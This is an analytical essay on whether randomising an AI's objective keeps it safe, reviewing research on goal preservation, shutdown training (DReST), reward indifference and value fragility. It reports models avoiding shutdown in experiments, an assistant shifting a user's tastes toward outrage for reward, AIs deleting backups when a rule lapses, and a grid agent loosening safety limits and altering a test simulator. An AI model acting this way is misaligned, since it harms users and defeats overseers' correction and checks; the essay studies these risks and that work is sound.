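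Some philosophers deny that a rational agent has to protect its goal. Suppose the paperclip agent drops its goal on Monday night and makes nothing on Tuesday. It has failed by Monday's standard, but it no longer has that goal on Tuesday, so it never fails at something it is trying to do. The usual reply is that a goal such as "as many paperclips as possible, ever" includes the paperclips made on Tuesday. On Monday the agent can see that dropping the goal would mean 10 fewer paperclips, so if it chooses by that goal, it will keep it.

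Each side describes a possible agent. The agents differ in whether their goal is about the state of the world at all times or only about their own success while they have that goal. Reasoning about rationality cannot establish which kind of agent a particular training process will produce.

Thorstad adds that agents may have several goals, including respect for what people want. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. An agent like that could prefer its present objective and still accept a new one on request. Concluding that it would resist requires knowing how much weight it gives each goal.

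The evidence from language models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models completely stopped resisting shutdown once the instructions explained how to comply.

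Thorstad thinks the models were mostly trying to finish the task they had been given. This seems plausible, but an agent that blocks a change in order to finish its current task still behaves like the first kind of agent. The experiment tested shutdown, not a change of goal, and newer models have since replaced the three it used.

### Influencing the next objective

An agent that can influence its next objective may steer towards an easy one. This is similar to tampering with a single draw, but if the objective depends on people or events the agent deals with every day, it may not need access to any machinery.

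Suppose an assistant earns 6 points a week from a user who wants careful news and would earn 9 a week if the user wanted outrage instead. Changing the user's taste takes 10 points off its total. Over ten weeks, the assistant earns 60 points if it leaves the user alone and 90 − 10 = 80 if it changes the user's taste. Over three weeks, it would earn 18 points without the change and 27 − 10 = 17 with it, so it leaves the user alone.

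Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a method which wrongly treats people's preferences as fixed can reward a system for influencing those preferences in ways people may not want. Limiting how far ahead the system optimises can help, but only partly. They also compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

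Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the example of a robot working at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink. It can judge age by appearance, which is right two-thirds of the time, or ask for identification, which loses it 1 point. A person checks 1% of the customers judged by appearance, and the robot loses a point for each mistake the person finds. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

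The robot gives everyone a wristband because it expects to work at the bar. If it optimised only for its job at the door, it would give wristbands only to people who look old enough. Giving them to everyone earns an average of 0.99 points per customer, compared with about 0.50 for judging by appearance.

One remedy is to make the later reward depend on something the robot can't affect. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if its expected probability is the same whatever the agent does. They base the bar reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The answer depends only on the customer's age, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands and serves only people it believes are old enough.

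If a random number from a machine the agent cannot reach determined the next objective, the choice would also be unriggable, and the agent would have no incentive to influence it. The agent would still have an incentive to prepare, as the second agent does when it gathers its stock despite having no control over Monday night's draw.

### Compensating the agent for a change

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other remedy is to pay the agent so that a change of reward makes no difference to it. Suppose the designers replace reward R with R′. At the moment of the change, the agent receives a one-off correction:

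correction = (best total it could have expected under R) − (total it expects under R′)

The first term compensates the agent for what it loses, and the second cancels what it would gain. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent which maximises R′ plus the correction behaves optimally for R until the change and for R′ afterwards. In the concert example, the correction cancels the profit from extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging by appearance at the door.

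With the correction, the agent with the press gets 10 points whichever good the designers draw. If they draw cups, it earns nothing on Tuesday but receives a correction of 10 − 0 = 10. The stock always yields 8 points, with no correction. So the agent builds the press, and since it gets 10 points with or without a draw, it will not give up any points to prevent one.

This removes the agent's incentives to resist the redraw or prepare for it, but also any deterrent the redraw might have provided. The agent treats its present objective as permanent and exploits it as thoroughly as it would if the designers had never planned a redraw. The redraw can still interrupt an exploit in progress, which limits how long the damage continues.

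The correction also has practical weaknesses. Calculating it requires an estimate, based on the agent's own beliefs about the world, of how well the agent would have done under the old reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the correction is unstable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected reward under R′, which should make the agent less indifferent to losing the correction.

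Small differences in the formula matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version for shutdown, which gives the system the reward it would expect once it has reached the point where someone can press the button. The system might still take a route that avoids that point, and in the examples, whether it does depends on details such as a small penalty for the detour. The naive version also gives the system no reason to build the same shutdown behaviour into any agents it creates.

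### Paying less for repeated choices

Another approach is to train an agent to have no preference about the change. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed this for shutdown, and Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested it on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). By their definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. They want an agent to choose at random how long it will run, and then do as well as it can in that time.

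To train this, they use a reward that depends on the agent's own earlier choices, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times without being able to remember previous rounds. In round i, its reward for collecting coins worth c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where λ is a number below 1, N is how many times it has already chosen this running time, k is how many running times are available, and m is the most it could have collected in the time it chose. Repeating a choice raises N and lowers the reward.

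With λ = 0.9, two running times and 32 rounds, an agent that collects all the available coins but always runs for the same time earns about 15.9 points. If it instead picks one of the two times at random, with equal probability, it averages about 32.7. It would earn slightly more by alternating, but it can't do that if it doesn't know what it did last time. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy gives every running time the same probability. Like the reward for varied sets of answers in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment, DReST produces random behaviour because it does not score each choice separately.

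They tested the method in *gridworlds*, small maps on which the agent moves one square at a time. In the main gridworld, the game ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Agents trained with ordinary rewards learned to press the button nearly every time and collect a coin worth 3. Agents trained with DReST pressed it about half the time, collecting the same coin when they did and a coin worth 2 when they did not, which was the best they could do in four steps. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

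Designers may not know m for a realistic task, so Thornley and colleagues also tried leaving it out. One running time then offered a coin worth 1, and the other offered a coin of a different value. The choice between running times stayed fairly random when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of m might be enough.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, they trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 with different designs. On the test gridworlds, DReST agents collected 74% of the coin value available in the running time they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for agents with ordinary rewards. The ordinary agents had done better on the training gridworlds, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random reduces overfitting.

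The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two small language models. The researchers trained the models on written descriptions of tasks, each with a choice between a short and a long run. They then tested a different kind of choice, in which a model could accept lower quality to make an early shutdown less likely. In one example, a speech would score 4 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, with a 60% chance of an early shutdown. The model could cut that chance to 30%, but the scores would fall to 3 and 8. Reducing the chance of early shutdown raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, even though the speech is worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

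| Model | Chose the longer run, before | After | Paid to delay shutdown, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 48.7% | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% | 50.2% | 42% | 23% |

The last two columns are average probabilities. Before training, delaying shutdown was both models' most likely answer to more than half of the questions. After training, it was their most likely answer to 1% or fewer. This is better evidence than the gridworlds that the training reduces resistance to shutdown, because the models had not practised giving something up to delay a shutdown. But a fully neutral model would never make that trade, and the trained models still gave that answer a probability of 23% to 30%. The Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so would have improved its work without any sacrifice. Both models were also answering multiple-choice questions,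 which is very different from acting on their own over many steps.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with no preference between running times will not give anything up to change the odds of a shutdown. The intuition is that it would be odd to decide by coin toss when you could have chosen freely, and then pay someone to bias the coin.

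Thorstad's main objection is that DReST lowers performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 100. A DReST agent chooses each run half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets full marks on Cullen and colleagues' measure because it collects everything available in whichever run it chooses. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but argue that an agent that always chose the long run might resist shutdown. They also expect the loss to be smaller in practice, because a deployed agent usually faces uncertain odds of shutdown and would work as if it could not change them.

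None of these experiments changed an agent's goal. If designers could extend the method to make an agent neutral about which goal comes next, the agent would treat the odds of each goal as fixed. An agent of the second kind would no longer give up 2 points to stop Monday night's draw. But it would still gather the stock, because it would compare 8 points for the stock with 3.3 for the press.

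## Whether the intended values survive

Even if randomising stopped a system from fixating on one target, the designers might still not get what they want. A system that makes paperclips on Monday and staples on Tuesday is fixated on neither, but its designers may have no use for either. The hope behind randomising is that a varied series of imperfect objectives adds up to a good result. That requires three things:

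- *Coverage.* Everything the designers care about counts in at least some of the draws.
- *Accumulation.* What the system achieves under one draw survives the next.
- *No lasting harm.* No draw leads to damage that later draws cannot repair.

### What the draws leave out

A random draw from every objective that a computer program could specify would almost never preserve the intended values. Arbital's *Random utility function* describes such a draw, in which the chance of getting utility function U is roughly 2^(−K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. Its thesis is that the attainable outcome scoring highest under such a function is almost certain to be close to worthless, like a universe full of paperclips.

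Arbital gives little argument for this thesis, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. Suppose the shortest program for an acceptable objective were only 50 bits long, about as much information as six characters of text. Designers who drew a new random objective every second would wait about 36 million years to get an acceptable one.

Real designers would draw from a list of sensible goals they had written themselves, so the calculation does not apply to them directly. They need to know how close a goal must be to the intended value before a powerful system can safely pursue it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, thinks it must be very close because value is fragile. Value has several dimensions, he argues, and losing just one of them can make the whole future worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out and criticises this view in a 2024 essay, *An even deeper atheism*.

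Boredom is one of his examples. An AI with every human value except boredom might work out the best possible experience and then repeat it for ever. Each repetition would be as exciting as the first for whoever was having it, but most people would think the future had gone badly wrong.

Random draws produce variety, but that may not fix this, because people want a particular kind. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* reproduces a summary of Yudkowsky's view that people don't want to get bored with breathing but do want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game, and that changing the shade of the pixels does not make it a new game. A random draw could just change the pixels every day. To get new games, the designers would have to specify which differences matter, which is most of what the AI was missing.

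An intelligent agent would not necessarily develop something like boredom. Trying new things is a good way to find better ones, but an agent that explores only to find the best option has no reason to continue once it is confident it has done so.

How much harm an omission does depends on how the things people value combine. Suppose there are ten of them, each scoring between 0 and 1, and the designers' list leaves one out, so that its score falls to 0. V can still reach 9 out of 10 if it is the sum of the scores, but it is 0 if it is their product. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that value behaves like a product for at least a few of its dimensions.

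Carlsmith doubts that anyone has shown this in general. The closest thing he has seen to a formal argument applies extremal failure to two similar value systems. If they stop agreeing outside familiar situations, the best outcome under one might be no better than a random outcome under the other. Carlsmith says this argument is not airtight, because it needs an account of when and why they stop agreeing. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference, such as removing boredom altogether rather than getting its strength slightly wrong.

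Carlsmith's other criticism is that the argument applies too widely. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, their ideal futures would be worthless to him. By the same reasoning, a person's own future self could be a threat, since reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith thinks that many people, given such power, would produce a future far better than paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values must be small enough to leave the future worthwhile, and an AI's might be among them.

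This seems a good reason to treat fragility as a matter of degree. But it doesn't show that a list of goals written by designers would be close enough. If everyone on the team forgot a dimension, it would be missing from every draw.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that optimising a slightly wrong long-term goal extremely hard leads to a roughly worthless world. He makes an exception for a goal that gives real weight to something exactly right. Randomising the objective does not obviously qualify for this exception. An AI that always gives the right objective 5% of the weight may keep some resources for it, but one that pursues the right objective on only 5% of days may use up those resources on other objectives before one of those days comes.

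### Goals that take turns

Randomly switching between objectives works well for goods that accumulate. Suppose a town has an AI that can develop one acre a day, and each morning a coin toss decides whether it builds houses or plants woodland. If there is plenty of empty land, the town will have about 30 acres of each after 60 days, give or take 4. The town gets both houses and woodland, although the AI pursued only one goal each day.

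The result is different if the town has only 100 acres, half houses and half woodland. The AI can then plant an acre only by demolishing houses, and build on an acre only by felling trees. After 60 days, the split has typically drifted about 8 acres one way or the other. The expected split is still 50 acres of each, so the town has paid for the building and demolition and on average gained nothing.

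Randomising the objective protects the intended values less well when the AI is more capable. Suppose a town has 50 acres of houses and 50 acres of woodland, and each day an AI is randomly assigned to maximise one or the other. If it can convert all 100 acres in a day, the town is entirely houses or entirely woodland every evening. Suppose also that the residents want both, so the value of the land to them is V = √(houses × woodland). V was 50 before the AI arrived and is now 0 every evening, even though each goal gets an equal share of the time. Redrawing the goal every hour would help only until the AI could convert all the land in an hour.

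Some goods also have to be present together. A hospital that has nurses one week and medicines the next gives patients less than half the benefit of having both. If V is the product of ten qualities and the AI provides only one of them each day, V is zero every day, even if the AI provides all ten equally often. Averages over time hide this, because each quality's average score is still 0.1.

### Safeguards that are sometimes missing

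Lasting harm is a particular danger if designers put their prohibitions into the draw along with the goals. Suppose an AI gets a new set of instructions each day, and a rule against deleting backups is missing from 5% of them. The chance that the rule is missing at least once in 60 days is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

On average, the rule applies on 57 of the 60 days. That would be good enough for a preference about how to format reports. But if the AI deletes the backups on one of the other three days, restoring the rule the next morning won't bring them back.

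A missing rule does not always lead to harm. If the AI would do what the rule forbids on only one in ten of the days without it, the chance of losing the backups within 60 days is 26%. The designers could also leave the rule out less often. To keep the chance of even one unprotected day in those 60 below 1%, they could omit the rule from only about one draw in 6,000, and over ten years that chance would rise to about 46%. An AI that expected the redraws might also use the protected days to prepare for an unprotected one.

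It would be much safer to keep prohibitions fixed and randomise only the goals. Carlsmith gives a reason to think that fixed prohibitions could provide much of the safety. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely, and argues that their most important motivations are those that make them reject options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. These motivations apply mainly to actions, not to long-term outcomes. They need not match human values exactly, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use without agreeing with people about every possible picture.

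Keeping prohibitions fixed leaves much of the problem unsolved, though. The designers still have to identify what must never happen and get the AI to avoid it, and the random draw doesn't correct their mistakes. Carlsmith acknowledges a problem with relying on such limits, known as the *nearest unblocked strategy*, in which an AI barred from one action takes a similar one that the prohibition doesn't cover. For instance, an AI that may not delete backups might overwrite them with blank files. Drawing a new goal might change whether the AI has a reason to do this on a particular day, but the prohibition still wouldn't rule it out.

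He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power, though he thinks it might work. Designers can at least randomise their inspections without randomising the rules, as police can move speed cameras without changing the speed limit.

### Moral views that conflict

The best positive case for uncertain objectives comes from ethics. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that designers should not give an AI a precise objective for high-stakes decisions about people's lives, because no such objective fits all of our strong moral convictions. He relies on theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. One of these, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions that each seem reasonable. With numbers for how well people's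 lives go, it works roughly like this:

1. Start with a small population, P, in which everyone has an excellent life at level 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding a huge number of people with lives barely worth living, at level 1, does not make things worse.
2. Giving everyone in that larger, very unequal population a life at level 2 is at least as good, because it removes the inequality.
3. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better still.
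4. But P is at least as good as any population, however large, in which every life is barely worth living, including the one at level 3.

The first three judgements together imply that the huge population at level 3 is better than P, which contradicts the fourth. Any objective that ranks all of these populations consistently must therefore violate at least one of the four judgements.

Eckersley thinks learning the objective from people would not solve this, since the same conflict will appear in their choices. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build an AI that rejects one judgement while people disagree so much about which to reject. He instead proposes two ways for an AI to represent its uncertainty.

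The first is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that the AI must leave at least two of the judgements in the circle undecided, because accepting three would settle the fourth.

The other is a probability for each comparison, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one judgement in the circle, so the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1. With four judgements, at least one therefore has a 25% or higher chance of being broken. In general, in a circle of n + 1 judgements, at least one has a chance of 1/(n + 1) or higher.

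Neither representation determines what the AI should do. Eckersley lists several options for an AI that can't rank its choices, including doing nothing, asking a person, looking for a clearly better option and choosing at random. The forum post *Aligned AI Needs Slack* proposes that AIs should accept a wide range of outcomes. A comment on it illustrates the same difficulty with an AI that gives every outcome a utility of 3. The AI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties, and it has no incentive either to deceive its creators or to avoid deceiving them.

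An AI that assigns each action a probability of being best could pick at random from those that are sufficiently likely, giving more weight to likelier ones. Eckersley compares this to quantilizing. He accepts that the AI would sometimes violate a moral principle, but its violations would not systematically favour one objective over the others. The AI could also take an action if it is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask for supervision.

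The theorems support uncertainty better than they support randomness. An AI that drew a new consistent ranking each day could go through the whole cycle. It might add the huge population one day, equalise and then improve everyone's lives on later days, and finally draw a ranking that favoured P, under which it would get rid of most of the people it had created. An AI that left the comparisons undecided and asked for help would not have to take the first step.

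### A lottery or a compromise

Randomising between moral views means picking one at random and acting on it, whereas compromising means looking for an action that is acceptable under several views. Suppose plan A scores 10 under one moral view and 0 under another, plan B scores the reverse, and plan C scores 8 under both. A coin toss between A and B has an average score of 5 under each view, so compromising on C is better. If C scored only 3, the coin toss would have a higher average score under both views, although the chosen plan would score 0 under one of them.

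A compromise needs some way to weigh the views against each other, which Eckersley considers a serious difficulty. For example, if designers fix an exchange rate between total and average wellbeing that suits today's population, a technology that allowed a much larger population could make the average practically irrelevant. He thinks a version of the same problem affects more elaborate schemes, such as a "parliament" in which moral theories vote, or a formula that prioritises whichever objective is doing worst.

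A lottery between views needs no exchange rate for comparing their values, because it uses only the action that ranks highest under each view. Someone still has to choose the odds, and the selected action could destroy things that matter under the other views. A lottery therefore suits decisions that are small, separate and easy to reverse. For a decision that could permanently shape the future, even a clumsy compromise between the views seems safer.

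Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He suggests that an agent unsure of what is right will be more tolerant, as uncertain people often are. He does not prove this, and the exception could be very large. People who can shut an AI down might threaten nearly every objective it could have, and resources are useful for most goals even if the agent is unsure which goal is right.

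### Agents without a fixed goal

Real agents may not have one fixed utility function, although much of the worry about extreme optimisation assumes that an AI does. Their preferences could depend on context, so that their utility would be u(outcome, context) instead of u(outcome).

A counting argument makes this look likely. With S outcomes, C contexts and k possible scores, there are k^S fixed utility functions and k^(S·C) that can vary with context. For three outcomes, two contexts and two scores, only 8 of the 64 possible functions are the same in both contexts, and the share shrinks rapidly as the numbers grow.

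Training may not remove this variety. Suppose designers train a system to go from A through B and C to D. A system that wants D from the start will follow that route, but so will one that wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. The designers can't tell the two apart by watching them in training. If an AI of the second kind tried to take over the world, it would meet more and more unfamiliar situations, and it might lose interest in the plan before finishing.

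This somewhat supports the idea that an intelligent system need not fixate on one target. But the counting argument is weak, because we can infer little from the number of possible functions about which one training will produce. Thorstad made the same objection to treating all reward functions as equally likely. A system whose goals shift can also do permanent damage before they shift again.

Preferences that depend on context are not random. People's goals change between work and home in ways that mostly make sense, and an AI's might follow patterns that its designers could study. Randomising the objective would make those patterns harder to see. If trained systems do not reliably hold a fixed objective, designers may also be unable to give them a new one every day just by announcing it.

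### How much a safe objective must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise the worry about coverage in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer has a true reward function, r\*, and gives an agent a proxy, r̂. Both functions are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

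One model defines catastrophe by comparing random action with the competent pursuit of a random objective. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that competently maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, somewhere between these two levels, so the skilled pursuit of a random objective is the model's standard example of catastrophe.

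Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to reach the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D/p

D is a KL divergence that grows as good outcomes become rarer. A capable agent aiming for a given outcome has some chance of achieving it, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest such chance for any outcome. Dividing by p reflects the need for backup plans. If each safe outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the designer has to identify about a million of them before the agent can expect to reach one.

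The bound depends heavily on the values used. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the corresponding figure for a random objective is 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the designer needs at least 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues have a far harder problem in mind. In their illustration, describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and a safe contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

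The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn about one from another. This assumption is unrealistic, as the authors acknowledge. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward, but the problem remains if a whole group is hardly more attainable than a single outcome. Human preferences probably have much more structure than this, which could make a safe objective far easier to specify.

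Marklund and colleagues do not discuss randomising the objective as a remedy, but their assumptions seem to cover it. They treat the proxy as random and let it depend on the true reward only through a message from the designer. If the designer sends a list of goals and a lottery picks one, the chosen goal can contain no more information about what the designer wants than the list did, and it will usually contain less. Averaging the list into one objective adds no information either.

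Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective measures the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulated safety tests. The AI reduces the number of power cuts by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and passes the tests by altering the simulator. Both tricks would still raise its score if the designers randomised the weights on the two measures. The designers could forbid each trick once they noticed it, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Fixed prohibitions have the same problem, although the theorem does not cover rules that judge actions directly.

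One form of randomising can still help. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can do better than a harmless, uninformed policy if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to that policy. Gumbel noise that the agent sees before it chooses can have the same effect as the penalty. But both methods work by making the agent a weaker optimiser. The theorem also guarantees only that some suitable proxy and some level of weakness exist, not that the improvement would be large.

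They consider continual feedback a more promising way to keep an agent both capable and safe. Their theorem assumes that the designer specifies the reward before the agent learns about its environment. If people can instead correct the objective as they watch the agent work, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, the designer need not foresee everything at the start. Each correction or answer adds information to the objective, unlike a random change.
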